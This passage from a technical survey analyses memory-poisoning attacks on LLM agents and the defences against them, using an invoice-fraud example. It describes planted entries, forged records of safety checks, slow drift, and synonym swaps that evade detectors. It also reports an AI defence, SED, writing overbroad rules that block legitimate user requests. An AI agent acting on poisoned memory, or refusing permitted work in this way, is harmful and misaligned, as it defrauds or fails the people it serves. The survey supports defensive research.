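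The opposite mistake is to read a late-stage rate as an end-to-end one. The abstract of the same paper highlights a range of 60% to 89% for how often agents acted on a poisoned memory they had already retrieved, but the introduction calls that range a retrieval rate. Torres and colleagues likewise report measuring activation "after retrieval", which could mean a share of the retrieved entries or of all runs. If a system stores 98% of poisoned entries and retrieves 65% of those, an activation rate of 60% means end-to-end success of about 38% if it is a share of retrieved entries, or 60% if it is a share of all runs.

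An overall success rate can also combine results from different studies. Gowda lists a rate of 11% for MINJA, calculated by multiplying a measured retrieval rate of 14% by an action rate of 76% projected from the original work. In Gowda's own test, GPT-4o-mini never took the attacker's action, and using that result would make the overall rate zero.

All these products concern one later session, but a poisoned entry can get many chances. Let w be the probability that the agent stores the entry, r the probability that it retrieves the entry in any one later session, and a the probability that it then acts on it. If the later sessions are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in n sessions is

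w × (1 − (1 − ra)ⁿ).

With GPT-5.4's figures for unrelated requests, the probability rises from 1.8% for one session to about 58% over 50 sessions if the sessions are independent. Real sessions are not, since an agent that ignores an entry once will probably ignore it again in similar circumstances. If every session had the same outcome, the probability would stay at 1.8%, so the real figure is probably between 1.8% and 58%.

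Still, the formula shows that it matters to a defender which rate is low. The result cannot exceed the write rate w, however many sessions follow, so keeping w low permanently limits the harm from one attempt, while a low retrieval or action rate may only delay it.

### Delay and slow drift

In tests by Piet and colleagues, waiting did not weaken the attack. They placed between 0 and 100 harmless sessions between the malicious email and the sensitive conversation, and the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed high throughout. It did vary, and they traced much of the variation to what else was in memory. When they shuffled the order of the 100 sessions 20 times for two of the memory designs, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for vector search and 33 for recent history kept in context. A delay test that uses only one sequence of sessions can therefore give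 a misleading result.

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to track a memory entry over time. It has 31 sequences of 5 to 60 sessions each, 680 sessions in all, and the poison enters at a marked point. Some sequences mix four kinds of work, and some begin with a long history of harmless conversations. Unlike a test with one poisoned session and one follow-up, this design can show whether an entry survives later updates to the memory.

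Other attacks make their change gradually. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory, covering chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations that looked at one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The article gives no success rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks escape these checks.

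A check on single steps can miss gradual drift. Suppose the invoice agent's memory stores the limit on what it may pay without asking, and a filter accepts any increase of up to 10%. Ten increases of 10% would raise the limit to almost 2.6 times its original value. To rule this out, the protected property has to compare the memory with a fixed starting point, not just with its previous state.

### The attacker's powers that a model must fix

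These experiments suggest that a threat model should state six attacker powers. Most of them affected a measured result when varied, and a guarantee can fail if the threat model doesn't specify the others.

1. **Channel.** This is every place where the attacker can put text, including the victim's query if the attack needs a trigger there. Gao and colleagues found higher corruption rates when poison arrived through tool results or messages from other agents than when it arrived as user input.

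2. **Number of writes.** A level 2 attack is impossible for an attacker limited to one entry. Failed attempts matter too. If a document has a 6.5% chance of planting a memory, as on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 20 independent attempts have about a 74% chance of planting at least one.

3. **Knowledge of the system.** Dash and colleagues allow the attacker only public documentation. Piet and colleagues let the attacker know the developer's instructions, the memory design and the tools, arguing that an attacker could learn much of this by building a similar agent and probing it. Torres and colleagues also separate outsiders from insiders, such as contractors who know colleagues' names and current projects. A defence that works only while its rules stay secret may pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

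4. **Adaptivity.** An older, fixed attack planted false preferences and beliefs in only 4% of Pulipaka and colleagues' cases on GPT-5.5, while an attack refined by automated search did so in 99.8%. In the tests by Piet and colleagues, emails refined against GPT-5-mini with Mem0 succeeded 85% of the time, but the same emails never succeeded against GPT-5 with Mem0. That zero is weak evidence that GPT-5 is safe, because nobody had refined an attack against it. A model should say how many attempts the attacker gets and what feedback each one returns.

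5. **Number of identities.** Most of these experiments involve a single sender or user, so they provide little evidence on this power. It matters whenever a system treats agreement as confirmation. If the invoice agent accepts a new account number once two senders have reported it, a fraudster with two mailboxes can satisfy the rule alone.

6. **Delay before activation.** The model should state how long an entry may lie dormant, and whether in sessions or in days. The 100 sessions in Piet and colleagues' tests are not a length of time, so they do not show what would happen in a store that deletes entries after 30 days. It should also say whether the attacker can return during the delay to reinforce the entry.

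For the invoice agent, the attacker might be someone who can send ten emails from two addresses, knows which product the company uses but not what is in the agent's memory, and can practise the attack on a private copy of the product. The attacker sends nothing after the tenth email, and the payment may happen at any time in the following 90 days. A developer can test a defence against that attacker or try to prove that it works.

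## Competing definitions of corrupted memory

Whether a developer wants to test the invoice agent or prove it secure, someone first has to say what the attacker must not be able to do to its memory. Researchers use at least four definitions of corrupted memory:

- Content: an entry is false or malicious.
- Outcome: the memory leads to an output that the attacker chose.
- Authority: the agent gives an entry more authority than its source ever had.
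- Influence: the memory would have differed, in a way that matters, if the attacker's input had differed.

The content definition applies to a single entry, and the outcome definition applies to a session in which the agent acts. The authority definition applies to an entry together with how the agent uses it. The influence definition compares two runs of the whole system, so nobody can check it by looking at the memory alone.

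### Content that is false or malicious

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which presents a multi-agent memory system, describes the most direct attack as a malicious agent writing false information to shared memory. It lists contradiction with established facts as one warning sign. Formally, let T(e) equal 1 if entry e is true and 0 if false. Memory M is then corrupted if T(e) = 0 for some e in M.

T is hard to find because identical emails from the same address could come from Harlow Paper or from a fraudster who has broken into Harlow's mailbox. Any check that uses only the email gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The software needs a source of truth outside the email, such as a phone call to Harlow.

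Checking new entries for consistency with old ones is no substitute. Like the risk score Faizan proposed, this check would flag Harlow's genuine change of bank, and it would accept a false number for a supplier the company has never paid.

Many entries are also neither true nor false. Gao and colleagues sort their attacks into those on facts, preferences, instructions and states. An instruction to send a copy of every monthly report to an outside address has no truth value. The word "malicious" is meant to cover it, but the same instruction is harmless if the address belongs to the company's accountant. Calling it malicious requires knowing who wrote it or what it will lead to, and its content includes neither.

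### An output the attacker chose

Experimenters usually use the outcome definition because they know what the attacker in their test wants. In their MemoryDojo benchmark, Yang and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a function ψ that takes the record of a session, τ, and returns 1 if the agent's actions and response carry out the objective and 0 otherwise. For the invoice attack, ψ(τ) = 1 if the session contains a payment to the fraudster's account. The wording of the memory entry doesn't affect the value of ψ, which is useful because memory systems often rewrite what they store.

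By itself, ψ does not show that memory caused the agent's behaviour. An assistant that recommends a company after storing a planted note might have recommended it anyway. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the retrieved memory changes the agent's behaviour in the direction the attacker wanted.

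Gao and colleagues look for such changes by removing entries. Let r be the agent's response with all the retrieved entries and r₋ᵢ its response without entry i. The influence of entry i is Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ), where d measures how much two responses differ. For two entries, they also calculate an interaction:

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ),

where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response with both removed. Suppose d is 1 if the payment goes to a different account and 0 otherwise. If the fraud needs both notes, removing either one stops it, and so does removing both. The interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the notes are two copies of the same false number, removing one changes nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed entries only one at a time would wrongly clear both copies.

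The outcome definition is less useful to a defender, who seldom knows ψ in advance. Under a literal reading, a poisoned note also counts as harmless until the agent acts on it. One could instead call memory corrupted if some future request would trigger the attacker's output, but then anyone writing the threat model has to specify which requests count.

### Authority the source never had

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as successful when an answer or action relies on a memory as a preference, decision, trust assignment, policy or permission that no entitled person expressed. Storing a claim, or repeating what its source said, does not count. For example, "An email says that Harlow has a new account" is an accurate report even if a fraudster sent the email, but it can do harm if the agent treats the new account as one the company has approved.

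SAFE-Mem enforces this with an ordered scale of uses:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

A description only reports what a source said. An attribute is a fact about someone or something on which the agent may base answers. A preference guides choices made for a person, a rule applies whenever its condition holds, and a permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust. Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which is the level of what it says, and an authority α(c), which is the highest level its source can establish. The agent may use the claim only up to the level

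λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

The user's own words have permission authority, while web pages, emails and documents have only description authority, even when text in them purports to grant a permission. Every claim also has a scope, which is the person for whom its authority holds. The software refuses an agent's tool call if an identifier in it, such as an account number, comes only from entries whose authority level is too low.

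Li and colleagues prove from these rules that an entry derived only from outside content, and not endorsed by a user, can never serve a request that needs more than a description. The channel through which the text arrived fixes α(c) at description, and λ(c) cannot exceed α(c), regardless of what the attacker writes or how many copies the agent stores. The proof assumes that the record of channels is correct, and it covers only requests that the system classifies as needing more than a description. A language model classifies the requests, and on this distinction it agreed with human labels for 94% of requests on GPT-5.6-terra and 85% on GPT-4o-mini.

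The test results show how much the choice of definition can matter. On GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem cut the end-to-end attack success rate on MPBench from 26.7% to 2.6%, but the agent stored the injected memory in 38% of attack cases, compared with 22% without the defence. If corruption is measured by counting false entries in the store, SAFE-Mem made it worse. Under Li and colleagues' definition, those entries are harmless as long as the agent uses them only to report what a source said.

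This definition deliberately excludes false facts presented with no more authority than their source has. If a web page gives the wrong opening hours and the agent reports what the page says, that does not count as corruption. The definition also accepts anything a user endorses, even if someone tricked the user into endorsing it.

### Influence, or noninterference

The influence definition is a version of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for computer systems in general in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They model a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user an output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

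Let w be the sequence of all commands so far, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after it. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with u if

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u) for every possible w.

One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples of noninterference concerns integrity, although researchers often use the property to express secrecy. If the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with a user, they cannot alter what that user reads from the file.

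For an agent's memory, let t be the trusted input, such as what the clerk types, and let a be the input that the attacker may control. M(t, a) is the memory that results from both, and V picks out the part of it that matters. The condition then compares two runs with the same trusted input:

V(M(t, a)) = V(M(t, a′)) for every t, a and a′.

This is equivalent to the deletion form. If deleting the attacker's input never changes V, then the runs with a and a′ both give the same V as the run with no attacker input, so they give the same V as each other. Conversely, a′ can be the empty input, so if replacing a with any a′ never changes V, deleting a doesn't change it either.

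Suppose V is the account number the agent holds for Harlow, and the clerk entered a number ending in 1111. Under noninterference, the agent must hold that number whether the attacker sends no emails or ten. If one email can change it to a number ending in 9999, the condition fails.

An investigator can apply the same idea to a single incident by rerunning it without the attacker's input. One pair of runs may not be enough, because language models don't always give the same output twice. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) saw results vary even with random sampling turned off. For such systems, the condition has to compare the probabilities of different outcomes, and testing it requires repeated runs.

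### Why strict noninterference forbids learning

A guarantee has to cover every input the attacker could send. The software can't identify in advance which emails come from an attacker, so a must include all email, including Harlow's. If V is the entire memory, the memory must be the same whatever any email contains. The agent could then not learn a delivery date or a new address from a supplier's email. The same argument applies to web pages, documents and tool results, so under strict noninterference the agent can't remember anything from the outside world.

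Li and colleagues' tests suggest that a rule close to this would keep agents from recalling much of what users ask them to remember. They ran a competing defence, TMA-NM, in a strict setting that withholds every memory derived from outside content. On GPT-5.6-terra, the attack success rate was 2.7%, about the same as SAFE-Mem's. But when users asked for something they had explicitly told the agent to remember, it gave the right content only 9.6% of the time, against 76% with no defence. Most of what users had asked the agent to remember had arrived alongside outside content.

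Choosing a smaller V relaxes the condition. The agent may then remember anything about Harlow, provided that outside input cannot change the account number it uses for payments. Endorsement also relaxes it, by allowing influence through a trusted step. For example, an email may affect a payment only if the clerk approves the number.

Noninterference researchers had a similar problem with systems where information may leave only after encryption. In a master's thesis on noninterference, Mardziel (2007) explains that the original definition could not express this rule, so later researchers changed which actions to delete. He also points out that the revised definition allows information from A to reach C if B acts in between, even if B's action has nothing to do with what A did. For the invoice agent, this would be like counting the clerk's click as approval when the screen never showed the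 account number.

### Eight cases

The table shows which definitions count the memory as corrupted in each of eight cases. For the influence definition, it compares each case with a run without the attacker, taking V to be everything the agent can retrieve, including the order.

| Case | Content | Outcome | Authority | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster emails a false account number | Yes | Yes, once the agent pays | Yes, once the agent uses it to pay | Yes |
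| A rival plants a true fact | No | Yes, if it wins the rival an order | Only if the agent treats it as the company's own preference | Yes |
| The clerk mistypes an account number | Yes | No | No | No |
| An attacker forges the agent's reasoning | Yes, as a claim about what the agent did | Yes, if the agent skips a check | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker changes the ranking of genuine entries | No | Yes, if the attacker gets the intended result | No | Yes |
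| Entries do harm only in combination | Only if one is false by itself | Yes, if the agent acts on the combination | Yes, if the agent uses them to pay | Yes |
| One user's habit misleads another, with no attacker | No | No | Yes | No |
| A defence writes an overbroad rule after an attack | Unclear, since a rule is not true or false | Only if the attacker wanted refusals | Depends on what the defence may decide | Yes |

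In the planted-fact case, a rival stationer might truthfully email that its paper is cheaper than Harlow's. Many people would call this advertising, but the influence definition counts it as corruption because the memory would have been different without the email. *MemoryGraft* (2025), which studies planted records of past successes, uses a similar test based on origin. It counts a retrieved record as poisoned if it came from the attacker's set, regardless of its content. This makes sense in an experiment, where every planted record is part of an attack, but in ordinary use it would classify a lot of helpful information as poisoned.

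The clerk's typing error is the reverse case, because it corrupts memory only under the content definition, even though the company may lose as much money as it would to a fraudster. Li and colleagues say explicitly that a user's mistaken statement keeps the user's authority. Proving noninterference therefore doesn't rule out typing errors, so a developer needs a separate check for them.

In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged memory entries recording safety checks that the agent never performed. Their attack, FARMA, assumes an attacker who can write to the memory store and mark an entry as the agent's own verified work. An agent importing patient records may then skip validation because its memory contains a record of having already done it. FARMA succeeded up to 100% of the time against undefended agents. The researchers'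 defence, SENTINEL, reduced the success rate to as low as 0% and wrongly flagged none of 326 genuine records. They left testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence for future work.

In the patient-record example, FARMA alters no medical fact, so comparing memory with the patient's chart would not reveal the forgery. The relevant source of truth is a reliable log of what the agent did. The forged entries also meet the authority definition because they give an attacker's words the agent's authority. But SAFE-Mem's proof does not cover them, because Li and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot write to the store or forge the record of where an entry came from.

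V needs to be chosen with care because an attacker may change how memories are ranked without changing their text. Lin and colleagues observe that retrieval determines which memories reach the model. Suppose the store has Harlow's old and current account numbers, both correctly dated, and an attacker gets the old one to rank first (in some graph memories, adding links can do this). Each entry is true and has the right authority, but the agent may pay into a closed account. If V covered only the text of the entries and not their order, this change would not violate even noninterference.

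Notes can also mislead in combination when each one is true. One note might correctly say that Harlow belongs to a company called Northgate. Another might give the account number of a different company called Northgate, which the fraudster has registered. A fact-checker who looks up each note separately would find nothing wrong. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the last of three plausible notes contains the attacker's address. Checking that note against a source of truth could expose it, although checking it for consistency with earlier entries might not.

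*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes harm between users of a shared agent when nobody is malicious. In one example, a user tells a hospital database agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later gives the wrong patient count to a colleague who meant the calendar year. In tests with GPT-4o, entries like this changed the results of 57% to 71% of later tasks. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and tasks that the agent otherwise got right, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use.

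Like noninterference, their test compares the agent's behaviour with and without the earlier user's entry. But their definition counts only harmful changes, because they want users to be able to benefit from one another's notes. The influence definition would cover this case only if the threat model treated every other user as a possible attacker. The authority definition already covers it, since the first user's convention had authority only for that user.

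SAFE-Mem's scope labels apply the same idea when another user is hostile. In a test of the MINJA attack on a shared patient-record agent, the agent drafted code for the wrong patient in response to 72% of the victim's questions, but the scope check blocked all of it from running. Without the check, 44% of the attacks ran. Under the outcome definition, the defence failed on 72% of the questions if drafted code counts as an output, but succeeded on all of them if only executed code counts.

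### Integrity and availability

So far, most of the harm has been to integrity, where the agent does something it should not, such as paying a fraudster. An attacker can also harm availability by stopping the agent from doing its legitimate work. The content and authority definitions are poor at detecting this because they apply only to entries that exist. If an attacker gets the agent to delete Harlow's genuine account number, Harlow goes unpaid even though the store contains nothing false or overly authoritative.

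Noor and Jiang studied a case in which the defence itself caused the harm. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews an agent's past actions and, when it finds a harmful episode, writes a security rule for future use. In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers planted an instruction that caused the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED detected the attack, but it sometimes wrote a rule that treated adding people as unsafe in general, rather than one against following such instructions from untrusted content.

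After one such episode, an agent running Nemotron completed 18 of 50 (36%) legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with 50 of 50 in the control runs. The rate was 52% in a second batch, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but at least one legitimate request failed in every poisoned run. The episode did not affect unrelated tasks, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts.

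The attack is limited because SED learns the rule only if the agent first falls for the injection, and three of the five models tested did not. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED's integrity, including an attempt to crowd a useful rule out of retrieval, and all five failed. *Membrane* (2026) found a similar imbalance in another defence that learns from experience. At a 20% poisoning rate, attempts to make the defence accept harmful requests raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while attempts to make it refuse harmless ones raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%.

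Whether SED's rule has authority it should not have depends on what the developer meant to delegate. If switching SED on means approving every rule it writes, the rule is legitimate even if it does damage. If the developer approved only rules against real attacks, SED had no authority to ban ordinary invitations.

The influence definition counts the overbroad rule as corruption, but it would also count a well-written one, because any defence that learns from attacks has a memory that depends on what attackers do. A better choice is to protect the results of legitimate requests instead of the stored rules, so an authorised user's invitation should go through whether or not an attack has taken place. This condition would allow SED to learn a narrow rule but not the overbroad one.

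Noor and Jiang got closer to this by testing each new rule on invented legitimate requests before SED saved it. Success on legitimate tasks rose from 52% to 88% with Nemotron and from 44% to 60% with gpt-oss-120b. Showing SED a similar harmless example when it wrote the rule raised success to 82% with Nemotron and 72% with gpt-oss-120b. Neither method fully restored success on legitimate tasks. SED also sometimes misclassified harmless behaviour as an attack and wrote a restrictive rule when no attacker was involved. Comparing runs with and without an attacker would not reveal this error.

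Noninterference alone cannot guarantee availability. An invoice agent that refuses every payment satisfies noninterference, because no email can change what the agent does. The threat model needs a second condition. For example, it could require the agent to make any payment the clerk requests to an account number the clerk has confirmed, if the company has enough money.

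## Theorems about detecting poisoned entries from their content

A detector that reads each entry and rejects the ones that look poisoned is easy to add to an existing agent because it needs no record of where an entry came from. To protect both integrity and availability, it has to reject the fraudster's note about Harlow Paper and accept a genuine one. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned entries it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean entries it flags. Several theorems about these rates hold only under conditions that are easy to miss.

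### MEMSAD as a game

Gowda's MEMSAD, from May 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to prove a detector works. Its theorems use three parts of the agent, written as the tuple (M, E, k), where M is the memory store, E is the encoder that turns text into an embedding of length 1, and k is the number of entries the retriever returns for each query.

The defender and the attacker play a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a detector and the attacker, who knows the detector, then chooses a set of entries to plant. The detector discards the entries it flags, and the attacker tries to maximise the share of targeted queries for which the retriever returns a planted entry that was not flagged. The game therefore measures success at the retrieve stage, regardless of what the agent does next.

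Gowda proves that an optimal threshold for the detector exists. This is a weak result, because the defender's objective in the proof depends only on the attacker's success. The strictest threshold in the permitted range is therefore always optimal, and false alarms can affect the threshold only by influencing which range is chosen.

### Why a lower score costs the attacker rank

Let H be the set of recent queries. The anomaly score of a candidate entry c is its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

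s(c) = max over q in H of cos(E(c), E(q)).

The idea is that a poisoned entry has to be close to the query it targets, or the retriever won't return it. To set the threshold, the defender scores N benign entries and calculates their mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂. The detector flags c if

s(c) > μ̂ + κσ̂.

Gowda's main tests use κ = 2 and N = 50.

Let q* be the query the attacker targets, and let R(c) = cos(E(c), E(q*)) be the similarity the retriever uses to rank c. If q* is in H and is the past query closest to c, then s(c) = R(c). By the theorem, s and R then have the same gradient, so any small, continuous change to the embedding that lowers the anomaly score lowers the entry's similarity to q* by the same amount. Gowda calls this gradient coupling.

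If a past query other than q* is closest to c, the attacker can lower s(c) somewhat without lowering R(c). But when H contains q*, s(c) is at least R(c), because s(c) is a maximum over H. Any entry that passes the detector then has R(c) no higher than the threshold, however the attacker wrote it.

Suppose benign entries have a mean score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The fraudster's note has a similarity of 0.75 to the past request "pay Harlow Paper", so the detector flags it. To avoid this, the fraudster has to reword the note until the similarity is 0.55 or less. If the store has a genuine note with a similarity of 0.60 and the retriever returns only one entry, it won't return the reworded note. But if the most similar genuine note has a similarity of only 0.50, a fraudulent note at 0.54 passes the detector and ranks first.

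The detector would also flag the genuine note at 0.60 if it arrived today, because the score measures how relevant an entry is to what people ask, and the current account number of a regular supplier is very relevant. The method works only if most useful entries score clearly lower than poisoned ones. Gowda's main test had no false alarms. In another test, the false alarm rate was 9% to 14% when the threshold was set with queries from the right subject area, and over 95% when it was set with random queries.

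### The certified radius

Gowda also offers a certificate, which says how far an entry must stand out before the detector is sure to flag it. Let s̄ be the highest similarity between q* and any benign entry in the reference set, and let Δ = R(c) − s̄ be the poisoned entry's lead over it. The certificate states that the detector flags c whenever

Δ > κσ̂ + η,

where η bounds the error in a threshold estimated from only N entries. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error is at most

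σ × (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) × √(2 ln(4/δ)),

where σ is the true standard deviation. For N = 50, κ = 2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about one standard deviation. In the invoice example, η is therefore about 0.05 and the required lead is 0.15. An attacker needs only a lead above zero to rank first, so the certificate says nothing about a note that leads by 0.04.

The certificate assumes that the benign sample is representative and that H contains q*. Its proof also assumes that s̄ comes within η of the true threshold, which need not hold, so the certificate needs this as an explicit condition. Suppose the clerk once asked about a new supplier on which the store has nothing useful, so that s̄ is 0.20. A fraudulent note with a similarity of 0.40 to that request, and less to all the others, exceeds s̄ by 0.20. That is more than the required 0.15, but the note's score is still well below the threshold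 of 0.55, so the detector accepts it.

Another theorem shows that MEMSAD needs close to the smallest possible number of benign samples to set its threshold. The theorem gives little indication of how well the detector then works, because the scores of poisoned and benign entries can overlap. Gowda estimates the gap between these scores for MINJA, the attack by an ordinary user of a shared agent. With that gap and normally distributed scores, even a perfectly placed threshold would misclassify about 17% of entries in an equal mix of poisoned and benign ones.

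### The deployed score is a different one

The detector that Gowda tested does not use the maximum alone. It averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent queries:

s′(c) = α × s_max(c) + (1 − α) × s_mean(c), with α = 0.5.

Appendix B of the paper tries to extend the results to this score. For the coupling theorem, it assumes that the gradients of the two parts do not strongly oppose each other, and wrongly concludes that any change that lowers s′ also lowers s_max. Suppose H contains two unrelated queries, "pay Harlow Paper" and "book a meeting room", and an entry has similarities of 0.60 and 0.50 to them. Its mean similarity is 0.55, so s′ = 0.575. A change that raises the first similarity to 0.62 and lowers the second to 0.30 gives a mean of 0.46 and s′ = 0.54. The appendix's assumption holds throughout, but the entry is now below a threshold of 0.55 and easier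 to retrieve.

The certificate does not carry over as stated either. The derivation in the appendix leads to the condition

αΔ > (1 − α)η_mean + 2η,

where η_mean is the amount by which the entry's mean similarity to past queries may fall below s̄. With α = 0.5, the required lead is η_mean + 4η. In a store that serves varied requests, the mean similarity may be only 0.20. If s̄ is 0.50 and η is 0.05, then η_mean is 0.30 and the required lead is 0.50. The entry would need a similarity above 1, which is impossible, so the certificate would cover no entries at all. The appendix says that the original condition "absorbs" this slack, but it does not show that κσ̂ is large enough to do so. What survives is a weaker certificate that depends on the mean similarity. The appendix itself notes that using the maximum alone (α = 1) would restore the guarantee, at the price of weaker detection of attacks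 spread over many queries.

### Synonyms and the query history

Gowda tested an adaptive attacker who knows the detector's threshold and replaces four or five words per entry with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the poisoned entries evaded detection, with almost no loss in retrieval. Gowda's explanation is that the coupling theorem covers continuous changes to an embedding, while replacing a word changes it discretely. If each swap moves the embedding by at most ε, then r swaps change both the anomaly score and the retrieval similarity by at most rε, which was about 0.02 in the tests.

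This explains why retrieval is barely affected, but the anomaly score barely changes either. Synonyms can therefore help only entries that were already close to the threshold evade detection. The reported figures also appear to conflict with the certificate. After the swaps, the MINJA entries still had a lead of 0.13 when the certificate required only 0.08, yet 80% of them evaded detection. Either the 0.13 is an average that hides smaller leads, or the certificate is false for the deployed score. The true evasion rate is uncertain because a separate table in the paper shows the detector still catching 80% of reworded MINJA entries. Gowda also proves that finding the smallest evasive edit is computationally hard in the worst case, but a simple search was enough here.

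The requirement that H contain q* is at least as serious. If H keeps only recent queries and nobody has asked about Harlow for a month, H no longer contains the request the fraudster is targeting. Someone who shares the agent could also push it out by asking many other questions. Gowda acknowledges a related failure, in which a colluding user makes q* untypical of the history. The assumption strongly affected the tests on AgentPoison, where MEMSAD detected none of the planted entries when the history contained ordinary queries, and all of them when it contained queries with the attacker's trigger. A defender would normally have no such queries until the attack was under way.

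Gowda gets the best results by combining MEMSAD with two other checks, one of which looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the defender puts into every legitimate entry. The combination caught every poisoned entry with no false alarms. But the watermark fails when the agent itself writes the poisoned entry, as in MINJA. In the main tests, the two checks that don't use the watermark caught 40% and 7% of MINJA entries, so at most 47% together.

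### What no content filter can do

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that no deterministic filter that looks only at the content of an entry m and a query q can have a "non-trivial" worst-case certificate against an attacker who adapts without limit. The filter f returns 1 to accept the entry or 0 to reject it. The theorem assumes that for any query, some fluent text is as similar to it as the attacker likes. Under this assumption, some harmful entry m* always satisfies f(m*, q*) = 1.

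As worded, this is false, because a filter that rejects everything never accepts a harmful entry. Sharma does not define "non-trivial", and excluding that filter would not be enough, since a filter that accepts only the sentence "The office opens at nine" is just as safe. A filter with a built-in list of every supplier's correct account number is also as safe, and it would be useful until a supplier changed banks.

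The proof also doesn't establish the full theorem. In the proof, the attacker adds a false claim to a long text on the right subject. This barely changes the embedding, so the entry stays above any minimum similarity. The attack therefore defeats a filter that rejects irrelevant entries, but this isn't enough by itself to defeat MEMSAD, which rejects entries for being too similar.

The missing condition is that the same text must be genuine in one situation and harmful in another. The email with Harlow's new account number meets it, since Harlow and a fraudster in its mailbox could send the same words. If p is the probability that a filter accepts this text for a given query, then

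P(accept, given genuine) = P(accept, given fraudulent) = p.

If a certificate guarantees that the fraudulent email gets through with probability at most ε, the filter also accepts the genuine one with probability at most ε. This version holds for randomised filters as well as deterministic ones, and it needs no assumption about embeddings. It also shows what would help. Sharma concludes that the software must record provenance when it writes an entry, but any reliable information from outside the text could separate the two cases. (SMSR's own certificate relies on a limit on the number of poisoned entries instead.)

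Experimental results are consistent with this. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a four-stage filter that catches 83% of indirect prompt injections. It blocked none of 360 false memories, which were plain statements such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. Karunanidhi argues that a better content filter would not help, because recognising such a statement as false generally requires knowledge from outside the text. In Gowda's tests, GPT-4o-mini identified every poisoned entry from its text with no false alarms, but those entries contained obvious commands.

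A filter that checks an entry when the agent stores it also lacks information about later requests. The model judge that Gao and colleagues tested at this stage received the candidate entry, a label for its source and a shortened summary of existing memory, but not the later request that would make the entry harmful.

Limits on computation lead to a different kind of impossibility. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for a given language model there is another that behaves almost identically on a set of harmful requests but also accepts them in disguised form. No efficient filter can tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones. Unlike Sharma's theorem, this one applies to a precisely defined class of filters. However, it concerns prompts rather than stored entries, and it proves only that such a model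 exists, not that the models in use are like this. Unlimited computing time might let a filter detect a disguised prompt, though it would not help a filter distinguish two identical emails.

### Moving the threshold of a model judge

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested whether a well-tuned judge does well enough in practice. The test was part of an evaluation of TMA-NM, a defence that relies on an entry's origin instead of its content. A language model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the software blocks the agent's action. The attacks used laundering, which makes untrusted content look trusted by passing it through the agent's own summary, a trusted tool or repetition. The test had 81 attack episodes and 27 legitimate ones across three models.

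| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When the judge allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of attacks succeeded. Only a threshold of 0 stopped every attack, and at that threshold the judge rejects everything. Louck attributes this tradeoff to the approach rather than the tuning, because laundered and legitimate memories both look benign to the judge.

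The sweep supports that explanation for this judge and these attacks, but can't establish it for every judge. The sample also has only 27 legitimate episodes, so a judge that blocks about one legitimate action in ten could still score 100%. Louck's accompanying theorem about defences that decide from content needs the same exception as Sharma's, because a gate that always refuses is safe.

The effectiveness of Louck's judge also depends on the model. In a separate test on eight models, the judge reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%, but on gpt-5-chat it flagged nothing and so gave no protection.

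### MemShield's limit on false alarms

*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) proves a bound on false alarms, not on missed attacks. The system examines the batch of entries the retriever returns for a query, four at a time in the main design. Its first stage ignores content and checks for signs of coordination, such as entries by the same writer, within a short period and with the same context label. If this stage raises no alarm, a model judge estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the system flags the batch if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

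The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns the ranking of past scores into an error bound. The defender first runs the judge on N clean batches. The method assumes that these and the next clean batch are exchangeable, which means, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines it, that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. The next batch is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 30 calibration batches and a threshold at the second-highest score, for example, a new clean batch can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top two of 31, which has a probability of at most 2/31, or 6.5%. The theorem gives a slightly looser limit:

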